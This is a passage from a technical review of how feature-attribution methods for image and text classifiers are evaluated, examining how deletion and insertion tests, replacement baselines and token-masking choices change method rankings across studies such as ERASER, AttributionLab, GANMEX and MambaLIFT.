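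This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The ranking would also be stable if the same methods really were the most faithful, and the distance measurements don't show which explanation is right. On the vision transformer, the insertion ranking was slightly unstable, which Picard and colleagues suggest is due to the model's architecture and training. Insertion rankings may therefore not be stable on a new model.

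### Forty versions of pixel flipping

An earlier experiment covered fewer attribution methods but included more realistic replacements. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, divided each ImageNet photograph into segments and replaced them one at a time. They used five replacements:

- the mean colour of the dataset
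- a single colour drawn from the same photograph
- the matching region of a random training photograph
- a classical inpainting algorithm, which fills a gap from the surrounding pixels
- a diffusion model, an image generator that fills the gap with realistic content to suit the rest of the picture

They removed the segments either most important first, as in the deletion test, or least important first. The table shows how three methods ranked for two of the replacements. IG is integrated gradients. LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer.

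| Place | Most important first, training photograph | Most important first, diffusion | Least important first, training photograph | Least important first, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IG | LRP | LRP | IG |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | IG | IG | Saliency |

The printed equation for the two scores appears to have "higher better" and "lower better" swapped. The paper's diagram of the curves gives the sensible version, in which a good method produces a small area under the curve when the most important segments are removed first and a large area when the least important are removed first.

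With the most important segments removed first, integrated gradients falls from first place to last when diffusion inpainting takes the place of training photographs. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings by comparing every pair of methods:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{1 - 2}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

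A tau of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. LRP stays ahead of saliency, but the order of integrated gradients relative to each of them reverses. Two random rankings of three methods have a tau of −1/3 or lower half the time, so this table is only an illustration. It shows that changing the removal order can have the same effect as changing the replacement, since removing the least important segments first with diffusion gives the same ranking as removing the most important first with training photographs.

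Neither replacement is clearly the right one. A region from another photograph looks natural on its own but doesn't match its surroundings, and Blücher and colleagues found that the classifier's confidence fell quickly as a result. Filling the region with a diffusion model avoids this mismatch but can restore what the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give an example in which one attribution method selects pixels at random and another selects them in a structured pattern. The diffusion model fills in both images with the same content, so the two methods get matching deletion scores.

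Blücher and colleagues' full experiment combined the five replacements with four numbers of segments (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet50. They used each of the 40 resulting set-ups to rank six attribution methods and a random order on 100 photographs. They obtained 17 different rankings when the most important segments were replaced first and 23 when the least important were replaced first.

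These counts show how easily someone could find a set-up that favours a chosen method. They don't isolate the effect of the replacement, because the number of segments and the model also varied. A swap between two poor methods also counts as a new ranking. With 100 photographs, another sample might reverse the order of methods with similar scores.

### How much does the replacement matter?

To compare the design choices, Blücher and colleagues used a score that does not depend on any attribution method. They removed segments in random order and averaged the probability that the model still assigned to its original class. They call this average the R-OMS ("reference out-of-model-scope") score. A high score means that the model still tends to classify the photograph the same way when much of it is gone. They then measured how much the score varied as each choice changed, using the interquartile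 range, which is the width of the middle half of the values.

| Design choice | Variation in R-OMS score |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.188 |
| Number of segments | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of segments | 0.037 |

By this measure, the replacement matters about two and a half times as much as the number of segments. But the measure tracks variation in the model's remaining confidence under random removal, and a choice could change that confidence a great deal without changing the ranking of methods.

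They also scored how closely each set-up's ranking matched the most frequent one, giving extra weight to the top places, and correlated these scores with each design choice. When they removed the most important segments first, the correlation was 0.57 for both the replacement and the number of segments. When they removed the least important first, it was 0.41 for the replacement and 0.53 for the number of segments.

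The five replacements have no natural order, so Blücher and colleagues tried every possible order and reported the highest correlation, which favors the replacement in the comparison with the number of segments. The number of segments therefore seems to affect the ranking at least as much as the replacement does, although it affects the model's confidence much less.

The effect of a replacement also depends on the segment size and the model. Filling segments with a flat colour left the model more confident when the segments were large, while the two inpainting replacements left it more confident when they were small, since small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. The two ResNet50s also reacted differently to the same mean colour. One had been trained with heavily altered images and had learned to ignore flat patches, so it still recognised photographs that were largely covered. The same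 baseline may therefore not remove the same amount of information from two models.

### Is the insertion ranking stable?

Blücher and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Picard and colleagues. Insertion and removing the least important parts first go through the same images in opposite directions. If an image has four segments, ranked A, B, C, D from most to least important, insertion starts with every segment replaced and restores A, B, C and D in that order. Removing the least important first starts with the whole image and replaces D, C, B and A in that order. Both tests include the image with only A intact, the one with A and B intact, and so on. With the same fixed baseline, the two tests therefore give equal areas and must rank methods the same way.

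Blücher and colleagues found 23 different rankings when they removed the least important segments first and 17 when they removed the most important first. Picard and colleagues, by contrast, found insertion more stable than deletion, though the two studies' experiments differ in several ways.

| | Blücher and colleagues | Picard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods | Six, plus a random order | More than 15 in the deletion test |
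| Replacements | Five, including two kinds of inpainting | Eleven on the ResNet50, none of them inpainting |
| Parts replaced | Segments of roughly 10 to 2,000 pixels | Pixels |
| Output tracked | Probability of the original class | Raw class score |
| Models | Two ResNet50s, counted together | ResNet50 and vision transformer, shown separately |
| Evidence of instability | Number of different complete rankings | Charts of each method's place |

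The choice of replacements probably explains much of the conflict. Blücher and colleagues sorted their 40 set-ups by R-OMS score. When they removed the most important segments first, the rankings agreed among set-ups with high scores, such as those using diffusion. When they removed the least important first, the top places agreed among set-ups with low scores, while the complete rankings agreed best among those with medium scores.

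Most of Picard and colleagues' baselines are flat colours, noise or scrambled pixels, and they say their baselines remove more information than Blücher and colleagues' replacements do. Their experiment therefore seems to lie towards the low end of the R-OMS scale. At that end, Blücher and colleagues also found that rankings agreed at the top when the least important segments were removed first, but disagreed when the most important were removed first.

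This happens because R-OMS determines how much room each test leaves for methods to differ. A random order scores an area equal to R-OMS in both tests. If R-OMS is 0.8, a method can beat the random order by at most 0.2 when the least important segments are removed first, because the area cannot exceed 1, and by up to 0.8 when the most important are removed first. If R-OMS is 0.2, these limits are reversed. When a test leaves little room, the scores are close together, so small differences can reorder them. Blücher and colleagues checked this by correlating the average gap between methods with R-OMS. The correlation was 0.88 with the most important segments first and −0.92 with the least important first.

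The same reasoning may explain the vision transformer's less stable ranking. Blücher and colleagues found that the vision transformer they tested responded to replaced segments much like the ResNet50 that ignores flat patches. If Picard and colleagues' transformer also stays confident when parts are missing, insertion scores would differ less between methods, and we would expect the ranking to be less stable. Picard and colleagues didn't report R-OMS scores, so this remains a guess. Testing it would require running both sets of replacements on the same methods and models with segments of a fixed size.

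Both papers indicate that insertion's ranking is most stable with crude replacements, but these also produce the images least familiar to the model. Blücher and colleagues found that, at the lowest R-OMS scores, a random order beat established attribution methods, whether they removed the top or bottom of the ranking first.

### Stable rankings can still be wrong

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already found one removal order stable and the other unstable. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 images. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. They replaced the removed pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours.

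When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked highest if they were replaced with the mean, while SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked highest if they were replaced with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, both replacements gave the same ranking, but the edge detector came out best.

An explanation that ignores the network can't be faithful to it, so the stable ranking here was wrong. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this partly to edge detectors giving low scores to large areas of even colour, which the test then removes first. Replacing these areas with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. Mean replacement also leaves outlines partly visible, because recolouring all the pixels along an edge changes its contrast without erasing it. Random colours destroy more of the edge. When the test instead removed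 the most important pixels first, random colours gave the edge detector a better score than mean replacement did.

Picard and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the stability that Tomsett and colleagues found. Tomsett and colleagues replaced at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels, so they never came near an image made entirely of baseline. However, their finding rests on a single comparison, because they tested only two kinds of replacement.

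They also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, to measure how consistently the methods ranked from one image to the next. With 100 of the most important pixels removed, alpha was 0.48 under mean replacement and 0.22 under random colours. Leaving out the edge detector reduced these figures to 0.37 and 0.13. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The baseline therefore affects both which method ranks first on average and how consistent the ranking is across images. Even under mean replacement, the average ranking is weak evidence of how the methods will rank on a single new image.

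Deletion rankings can also be misleading even when they stay stable across baselines. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, compared six attribution methods on ImageNet, with zeros and with random noise as the test's baseline. The plain gradient and two variants of it, guided backpropagation and DeConvNet, were the top three methods under both baselines. But deleting pixels at random also lowered the class score quickly, and in the early steps it was faster than some of the attribution methods.

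Wang and Wang point out that the three leading methods, like random deletion, pick scattered pixels, while the other three pick connected regions. To test whether scattering itself mattered, they deleted random pixels within the region that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the output faster than deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order or at random across the whole image, so location and scattering both contribute. Scattering can improve a method's score whether the baseline is zeros or noise. Agreement between those two baselines therefore doesn't show that the leading methods found the pixels the network relied on.

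*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) also argues that the shift away from the training distribution often causes poor attribution maps to rank above better ones. Deletion and insertion are still used, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a new attribution method directly on the two scores, with insertion starting from a blank image. This training fits the method to the replacements used in those scores, so good results on the same tests are only weak evidence of how the method would rank with another baseline.

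## Does a method gain when its own baseline matches the test's?

Integrated gradients with a black baseline measures how much each pixel adds to the output compared with a black pixel. A deletion test that blackens pixels measures nearly the same thing. By completeness, the integrated gradients scores add up to the total drop in output once the test has deleted every pixel. Occlusion that blackens one pixel at a time is closer still, because each score is exactly the drop the test would record if it deleted that pixel first. A method whose baseline matches the test's may therefore win because of that match rather than because it explains the model better.

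In a linear model, a matched baseline guarantees the best possible order. In other models it often helps, but without a guarantee. For example, $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1) + 0.4x_3$ outputs 1.4 when all three features are 1. The table gives the deletion areas (lower is better) for integrated gradients on this model with two baselines, each scored by two tests.

| Method's baseline | Scores | Area when the test uses 0 | Area when the test uses 0.5 |
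|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Each version wins the test that shares its baseline, although the model and the rule for computing scores are the same in both rows.

Occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives the scores 0, 0 and 0.4, so the zero test deletes $x_3$ first and the area is 2.7. This is worse than the 2.5 for integrated gradients, because occlusion misses the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both methods use the test's baseline, so the gap reflects a difference between their rules.

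### A network with a known background

The method's baseline and the test's can also match each other while both are wrong for the model. Showing this requires a network whose right baseline is known. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built one by setting the weights by hand. Training on designed data wouldn't have been enough, because a network they trained on images with one object in the centre and another near the edge reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the central object.

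Their hand-built network receives images with four coloured patches on a nearly black background, (20, 20, 20) on the usual 0–255 scale. It counts the pixels of each patch colour and picks the most common one. Pixels of the winning colour count in its favour, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect. Any other colour activates extra channels with random connections, which imitates how a trained network can react to unfamiliar input. Pure black, (0, 0, 0), is one of these colours, though people can hardly tell it from the background.

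Integrated gradients and occlusion both passed the faithfulness test when their baseline was the true background and failed it when their baseline was pure black. The pass mark was an F1 score of 0.5. F1 combines precision (the share of total attribution that lies on pixels that matter) with recall (the extent to which those pixels receive attribution).

Zhang and colleagues plot precision without printing the values, but one value for integrated gradients follows from the definitions. With the true background as baseline, every background pixel scores exactly zero, and every other pixel counts for or against the winning colour, so precision must be exactly 1 if the signs of the scores are ignored. The same would be true for a network with random weights, so this part of the improvement is no evidence that the method tracks what the network does. Recall and the signs of the scores are more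 informative because they depend on the network. Matching the baseline helps occlusion less because occlusion replaces blocks of five by five pixels, and background pixels beside a patch share the block's score.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the deletion and insertion tests on this network, with pure black as the replacement. Integrated gradients ranked first of eight methods on both tests but seventh when scored against the correct answer. The paper's list of settings gives the true background as the baseline for integrated gradients in this run, but its discussion of the results gives pure black. The seventh place suggests the baseline was pure black. If so, the method scored well on the tests because both used a baseline that made the network behave erratically.

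The rest of the ranking was also unreliable. An information-bottleneck method, which finds important regions by restricting the information that passes through a hidden layer, ranked second against the correct answer but last on deletion. The ranks in the paper give correlations with the correct order of −0.36 for insertion and −0.19 for deletion. The paper reports 0.02 and 0.47, which don't follow from its own table, but even those values would make the tests poor guides to the correct order.

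### One new baseline for three methods

In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) changed the baseline and kept the methods the same. They wanted to explain why a classifier assigned an image to one class rather than another specific class, such as 0 rather than 6 for a digit. Their baseline is a realistic image that the classifier assigns to the second class and that is as close as possible to the original. For a 0, this is roughly the same digit redrawn as a 6. The baseline is produced by a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Shih and colleagues added the classifier under study to this training.

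They used this baseline with integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each internal activation with its value on the baseline and passes the differences back to the input. Their version of the deletion test changes a pixel of brightness $x$ to $1 - x$ and tracks the gap between the scores of the two classes. The table shows how far that gap fell over the first 100 steps with a black baseline and with the generated one. A larger fall is better. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

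| Dataset | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.614 → 1.421 | 0.505 → 0.724 | 0.705 → 1.221 |
| SVHN | 0.346 → 0.921 | 0.377 → 0.621 | 0.317 → 0.549 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.298 → 0.494 | 0.323 → 0.451 | 0.441 → 0.440 |

Integrated gradients leads on none of the three datasets with black baselines and on all three with generated baselines. On MNIST, switching to the generated baseline raises its score by 0.807, while the largest gap between any two methods with a black baseline is 0.200. A paper that ran integrated gradients with its default baseline and occlusion with the generated one would report that occlusion wins, 1.221 to 0.614, even though integrated gradients scores higher when both use the generated baseline.

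The gain also depends on the method's rule, however, because the same change of baseline improved integrated gradients by 0.807 but DeepLIFT by only 0.219 on MNIST, and it didn't improve occlusion on CIFAR-10.

Matching probably accounts for some of the gain. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so where the image and the generated baseline differ, the baseline's value is usually $1 - x$. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, including those where a white stroke would turn the 0 into a 6, so the test flips them late. The generated baseline can give these pixels high scores. The test also measures the gap between two classes, and of the two baselines, only the generated one depends on the second class.

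Another measure in the paper replaces no pixels. House numbers rarely reach the left and right edges of an SVHN image, so Shih and colleagues divided the average attribution at those edges by the average in the centre, where a lower ratio is better. All three methods scored 0.268 with a black baseline. With the generated baseline, integrated gradients scored 0.113, DeepLIFT 0.123 and occlusion 0.100. The generated baseline therefore still helps when the test replaces no pixels, but integrated gradients no longer leads. Occlusion also came first on MNIST, by 0.327 to 0.249, when Shih and colleagues retrained the classifier on images with the top-scoring pixels removed.

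### Tabular data

Matching the test's baseline doesn't seem to guarantee a gain. In the tabular experiment by Haug and colleagues, the test replaced features with random values, but baselines drawn uniformly at random from each feature's range often did little or no better than a random control. The same was true of the maximum distance baseline, which is the valid input furthest from the row under study. On average, the constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation baselines (the last drawn from training rows) gave attributions with more discriminative power, meaning a larger drop in the model's F1 score. Haug and colleagues don't specify the distribution of the test's noise, so it isn't clear how closely the uniform baseline matched it.

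Haug and colleagues' explanation is that attributions improve as the baseline becomes more like real data. Uniform draws can produce combinations of values that no real row would have, and the furthest valid input may be an outlier. This explanation fits the expectation baseline better than the Gaussian one, which adds noise around the row being explained and needn't resemble the rest of the data. The constant baseline may have done well for a simpler reason, which is that they rescaled the continuous features to have a mean of zero, so a zero baseline was also a mean baseline for those features. A zero baseline could do much worse on unscaled data.

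The ranking of baselines also differs between kinds of data. Haug and colleagues point out that the uniform baseline had been competitive in the image experiments of *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*.

### Giving a rival the same baseline

The preprint *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) separates these effects better than most comparisons do. Its method explains VMamba, an image classifier that processes an image as a sequence in four directions. Like integrated gradients, MambaLIFT divides up the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on a baseline, and it averages the result over four baselines of random noise. Its closest rival, MambaLRP, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to the same family of models. MambaLRP divides up the class score itself and has no baseline to set.

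The comparison had several safeguards:

- Kakati and Puhan chose the settings on 1,000 ImageNet images and scored the methods on 1,000 others.
- They specified in advance that the main test would replace pixels with the mean colour.
- They repeated the test with a Gaussian blur, without recomputing any attributions.
- They ran integrated gradients twice, once with the mean colour as its baseline and once with the same four noise images that MambaLIFT used.

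The score is the area under the curve when the least important pixels are replaced first, minus the area when the most important are replaced first. A higher score is better. These are the results for mean-colour replacement on two sizes of VMamba.

| Method and baseline | VMamba-T (smaller) | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT, noise | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP, none | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, noise | 2.54 | 2.68 |
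| Integrated gradients, mean colour | 0.42 | 0.49 |

On the smaller model, MambaLIFT beats integrated gradients by 1.62 points when both use a noise baseline. With noise for MambaLIFT and the mean colour for integrated gradients, the margin is 3.74. Switching integrated gradients from the mean colour to noise therefore improves its score by 2.12 points, more than the 1.62 gained by switching to MambaLIFT with the same noise baseline.

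The bottom row also counts against a simple matching theory. Integrated gradients does far worse with the mean colour than with noise, even though only the mean colour matches the test exactly. Averaging over four noise images can't fully explain this, because a single blurred baseline scored 2.11 on the images used for choosing settings, against 0.32 for the mean colour. The way Kakati and Puhan rank pixels doesn't explain why the mean colour did so much worse than the other baselines, because they rank them the same way for every baseline. They use the size of each pixel's score and ignore its sign, so the test deletes pixels that counted against the class along with those that supported it. This breaks the guarantee for linear models, which assumes signed scores.

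Under blur, MambaLIFT kept its lead over integrated gradients with noise, though the 95% confidence interval for that lead on the smaller model fell from 1.54–1.70 to 1.18–1.34. Its lead over MambaLRP nearly vanished. The interval fell from 0.22–0.35 to 0.003–0.118 on the smaller model, and from 0.03–0.16 to between −0.03 and 0.09 on the larger one. Kakati and Puhan call MambaLIFT "non-inferior" on the smaller model and equivalent on the larger, by criteria they had set beforehand with a margin of 0.10. They conclude that MambaLIFT's advantage depends on the replacement.

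MambaLIFT's noise baseline did not directly match either test, but it may have matched the main one indirectly. Kakati and Puhan chose the baseline and one numerical setting by their scores on the mean-colour test, which was also the main test. Using new images for the main test guards against settings that suit only the tuning images, but the settings could still favour mean-colour replacement. On the tuning images, MambaLIFT's best score was 4.10 with noise, 3.83 with a mean-colour baseline and 3.74 with a blurred one, so it beat MambaLRP's 3.85 only with noise. MambaLRP's one numerical setting went through the same kind of search, but MambaLRP had no baseline to choose.

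### Is the baseline part of the question?

One can object to controlling for the baseline, because it is part of what a person wants to know. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* treats the baseline as a definition of what it means for a feature to be missing. On that definition, integrated gradients is right to ignore pixels of the baseline colour, since features that are already missing should get no credit. A doctor who wants to know why a model rates one patient as a higher risk than a typical patient needs a typical patient as the baseline, and someone who wants to know why a digit is a 0 and not a 6 needs a 6. Insisting on a black baseline for the sake of equal treatment would test the method on a question nobody had. By this argument, the generated baselines' higher scores are fair, and a test that shares the baseline tests the right question.

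This is a good argument about finished tools, because a user gets the rule and the baseline together, and a well-chosen baseline is a real contribution. It doesn't support the claim that one rule is better than another. Testing that requires running both rules with the same baseline. The argument also requires the baseline to be chosen to fit the question being asked. Kakati and Puhan write that the reference "defines the explained quantity", yet they picked noise because it scored best, even though few people want to know why a photograph shows an elephant compared with random pixels.

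Each entry in a results table should therefore name both the method and its baseline, such as "integrated gradients, four noise images", as Kakati and Puhan's tables do. "Integrated gradients" alone could refer to a result of 0.42 or 2.54 on the same model and test. Gradient times input should be labelled "zero", and Grad-CAM and MambaLRP "none". If the baseline was chosen by a search, the entry should also give the replacement used in that search. Readers could then see that MambaLIFT's noise baseline was chosen using a mean-colour test, and give more weight to its result under blur.

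## What counts as a missing word when methods for text are compared?

Because pixel brightness runs along a scale, a test can grey out part of a photograph and still have a possible image. A language model, however, works with a fixed vocabulary. No entry lies halfway between "great" and "awful", and in most models no entry stands for the absence of a word.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the example sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." The table shows seven ways to remove "great".

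| Way of removing "great" | What the model receives | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "It's also, clearly, fun." | The text is shorter, and "fun" moves up one position |
| Mask token | A symbol that some models learn to fill in during their first training | The symbol signals a hidden word, and the model may not have met it since that training |
| Padding token | A filler symbol that normally follows the end of a short text | The filler now sits in mid-sentence |
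| Unknown token | A symbol for anything outside the vocabulary | The sentence seems to contain a rare word |
| Zero embedding | All zeros at that position | The zeros match no token |
| Hiding from attention | The full sentence, but other positions can't read "great" | The other positions spread their attention over the remaining words |
| Fill-in | "It's also, clearly, good fun." | The new word has a meaning of its own |

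Deleting a word changes the position of every later word, although it looks like the most natural option. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead hides tokens from attention, to avoid this shift and to avoid splitting the text into tokens again. The names of the options can also mislead. In Kim and colleagues' paper, "zero" means token number zero in the vocabulary, which is the padding token, while in other papers it means an embedding of zeros.

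Kim and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement matters by replacing the second comma in a sentence. With the comma in place, their classifier gives the sentence a score of 0.979 for positive sentiment. A padding token lowers the score to 0.890, which makes the comma look fairly important. The word "a" lowers it only to 0.977, so the comma looks irrelevant, while the word "not" lowers it to 0.457, so the comma looks decisive.

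### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most comparisons of attribution methods for text use two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the text $x$, and $r$ for the words that an explanation highlights. Then

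$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so lower is better. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues highlight the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

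The formulas don't specify what replaces the missing words. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) write both measures with an explicit replacement function, which plays the same role as $\Pi$ in the deletion test. The function replaces far more tokens in sufficiency, where keeping the top 1% means replacing the other 99%.

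*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example of the effect. A classifier rates the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1% positive, and integrated gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as the most important words. The table shows the model's confidence as the words are removed one after another.

| Word removed | Unknown token | Deletion |
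|---|---|---|
| "beautiful" | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| then "images" | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| then "solemn" | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| then "The" | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| then "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

For the same model and explanation, the comprehensiveness of the three highlighted words is 27.4 points with unknown tokens and 11.1 points with deletion. The last row shows a problem with sufficiency. An explanation that highlighted only "words" would score 4.3 or 4.5 points, which is close to perfect, because this model happens to classify a nearly empty text as positive.

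The two measures can also rank methods differently. On film reviews in ERASER, plain gradients scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 to 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 to 0.097, where lower is better). LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many partly erased copies of the text, scored best on both.

### Early experiments with text classifiers

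The first experiments on replacements for words mostly used BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole text at once, and its close relative RoBERTa. Researchers fine-tune such models, or train them further on one task, to classify texts.

Kim and colleagues compared three versions of an attribution method that removes one token at a time and measures the change in the classifier's output. One version replaces the token with a padding token and another with an unknown token. The third, *input marginalisation*, averages the classifier's output over all the words BERT considers plausible in that position, weighted by their probability. To score the versions, Kim and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the tokens in 700 film-review sentences, starting with the most important. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.528 for padding, 0.517 for unknown tokens and 0.497 for marginalisation.

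The test also drew its replacement words from BERT, so it shared a baseline with the winning version. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the test with another replacement, and the margins are so small that doing so might change the ranking. They also compared the scores with sentiment labels that people had given to single words. This check doesn't use replacements, but it measures agreement with people. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053 under marginalisation and 0.175 under padding.

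Marginalisation is also biased. The average includes the original word, so a word that BERT can predict from its neighbours gets a low score even if the classifier relies on it.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution methods without replacing words. They added invented tokens to part of the training data, so that the tokens alone determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In the harder versions, a token counted only if another was present, or the order of two tokens decided the label. The trained models got at least 99.7% of such texts right, while models without this training scored 50%, so the trained models must have used the invented tokens. A good attribution method should rank those tokens highest.

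The table gives BERT's results as the share of top-ranked tokens that were correct, averaged here over the nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. Gradient norm is the size of the gradient for each token.

| Method and baseline | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm, none | 0.98 |
| LIME, unknown token | 0.83 |
| LIME, mask token | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token | 0.65 |
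| Gradient times input, zero embedding | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero embedding | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token | 0.36 |

Integrated gradients ranks above gradient times input with a mask baseline and below it with a padding baseline. The top two methods keep their places whichever baseline they or the other methods use. On an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, the choice of baseline could change even which method came first. For toxic comments with a shortcut that needed two tokens, integrated gradients scored 0.95 with a zero baseline but 0.71 with an unknown-token baseline, while LIME scored 0.85 with unknown tokens. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little.

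Hase and colleagues studied the test's baseline rather than the method's, starting with how badly each replacement disturbs a model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two datasets, then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways. Hiding tokens from attention and using the mask token lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Fill-ins from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

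Hase and colleagues treat a loss of accuracy as a sign that the input is out of distribution. That inference is doubtful when missing words are filled in, because the new words can change the correct label. For example, "It's also, clearly not great fun" is ordinary English, and a classifier that labels it correctly will disagree with the original label.

Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation's score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains each judgement by masking the word. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for a lone mask token. That token never appeared alone in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights. Hase and colleagues accept that, for one trained model, the replacement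 undoubtedly caused the fall in confidence.

Their remedy is to train the model on texts with most tokens missing. This improved accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between replacements. It also changed the order of some explanation methods. Anchors, which searches for words that almost guarantee the prediction, was compared with LIME on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary BERT, Anchors had the better (lower) sufficiency, at 11.93 points against 20.00 for LIME. On the retrained BERT, LIME had the better sufficiency, at 27.08 against 30.96 for Anchors. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The replacement was the same throughout, so the reversal came from the change in how the model handled it.

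First place was much steadier. A search method that Hase and colleagues introduced came first in all ten comparisons on ordinary models (five datasets, two measures each) and in nine of ten on retrained models. But this method searches directly for the words that score best on comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and it hides the other words from attention as the test does, so its lead is weak evidence that it would win with a different replacement for missing words.

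Crothers and colleagues compared models using a single attribution method, integrated gradients. They replaced the words with the highest attributions with unknown tokens until the prediction changed, and gave a higher score when this took fewer words. On Wikipedia comments, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, although the two models were about equally good at detecting toxic comments. RoBERTa's prediction never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. Most of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such scores can be used to compare explanations of the same model, but not to determine which model is easier to explain.

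### Models that predict the next word

Current large language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Most never train with a mask token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, ranked six attribution methods and a random order on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive model. One was fine-tuned for the classification task, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions.

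Their main test uses a second language model as an editor:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens of a text, and the test blanks out the top 10%.
2. The editor fills the blanks with words meant to change Gemma's prediction to its second choice.
3. If the prediction doesn't change, the test blanks out another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.
4. The best method is the one that needs the fewest blanks.

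Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared the rankings of methods from three editors with those from deleting words, replacing them with unknown or mask tokens, and hiding them from attention. They report that the rankings were consistent across editors but differed significantly under the other approaches.

Some methods' results are too close to rank reliably, even when only the editors are compared. On film reviews with the fine-tuned model, gradient norm needed 32% to 36% of the tokens and gradient times input 40% to 42%, whichever editor filled the blanks. Integrated gradients, KernelSHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) and the random order were within 1.6 points of one another for each editor. On news articles, gradient times input was fourth with one editor and first with another, but the gaps were about a point. A change in the order of such close methods would lower a rank correlation but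 give little evidence about which method is better.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how unusual the altered texts were. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of such texts for each method of choosing words, using the instruction-following model on film reviews. Erasure is occlusion with a zero replacement.

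| Replacement | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Unknown token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Hiding from attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Three editors | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 |

The deletion row matters most for comparing methods, because deleting the words that KernelSHAP picks produces odd text four times as often as deleting those that gradient norm picks. A deletion test therefore evaluates the two methods under different conditions, which may explain part of any gap between them. On the fine-tuned model, no replacement made more than 2.3% of texts out of distribution by this measure, so odd text is less likely to explain any change in ranking there.

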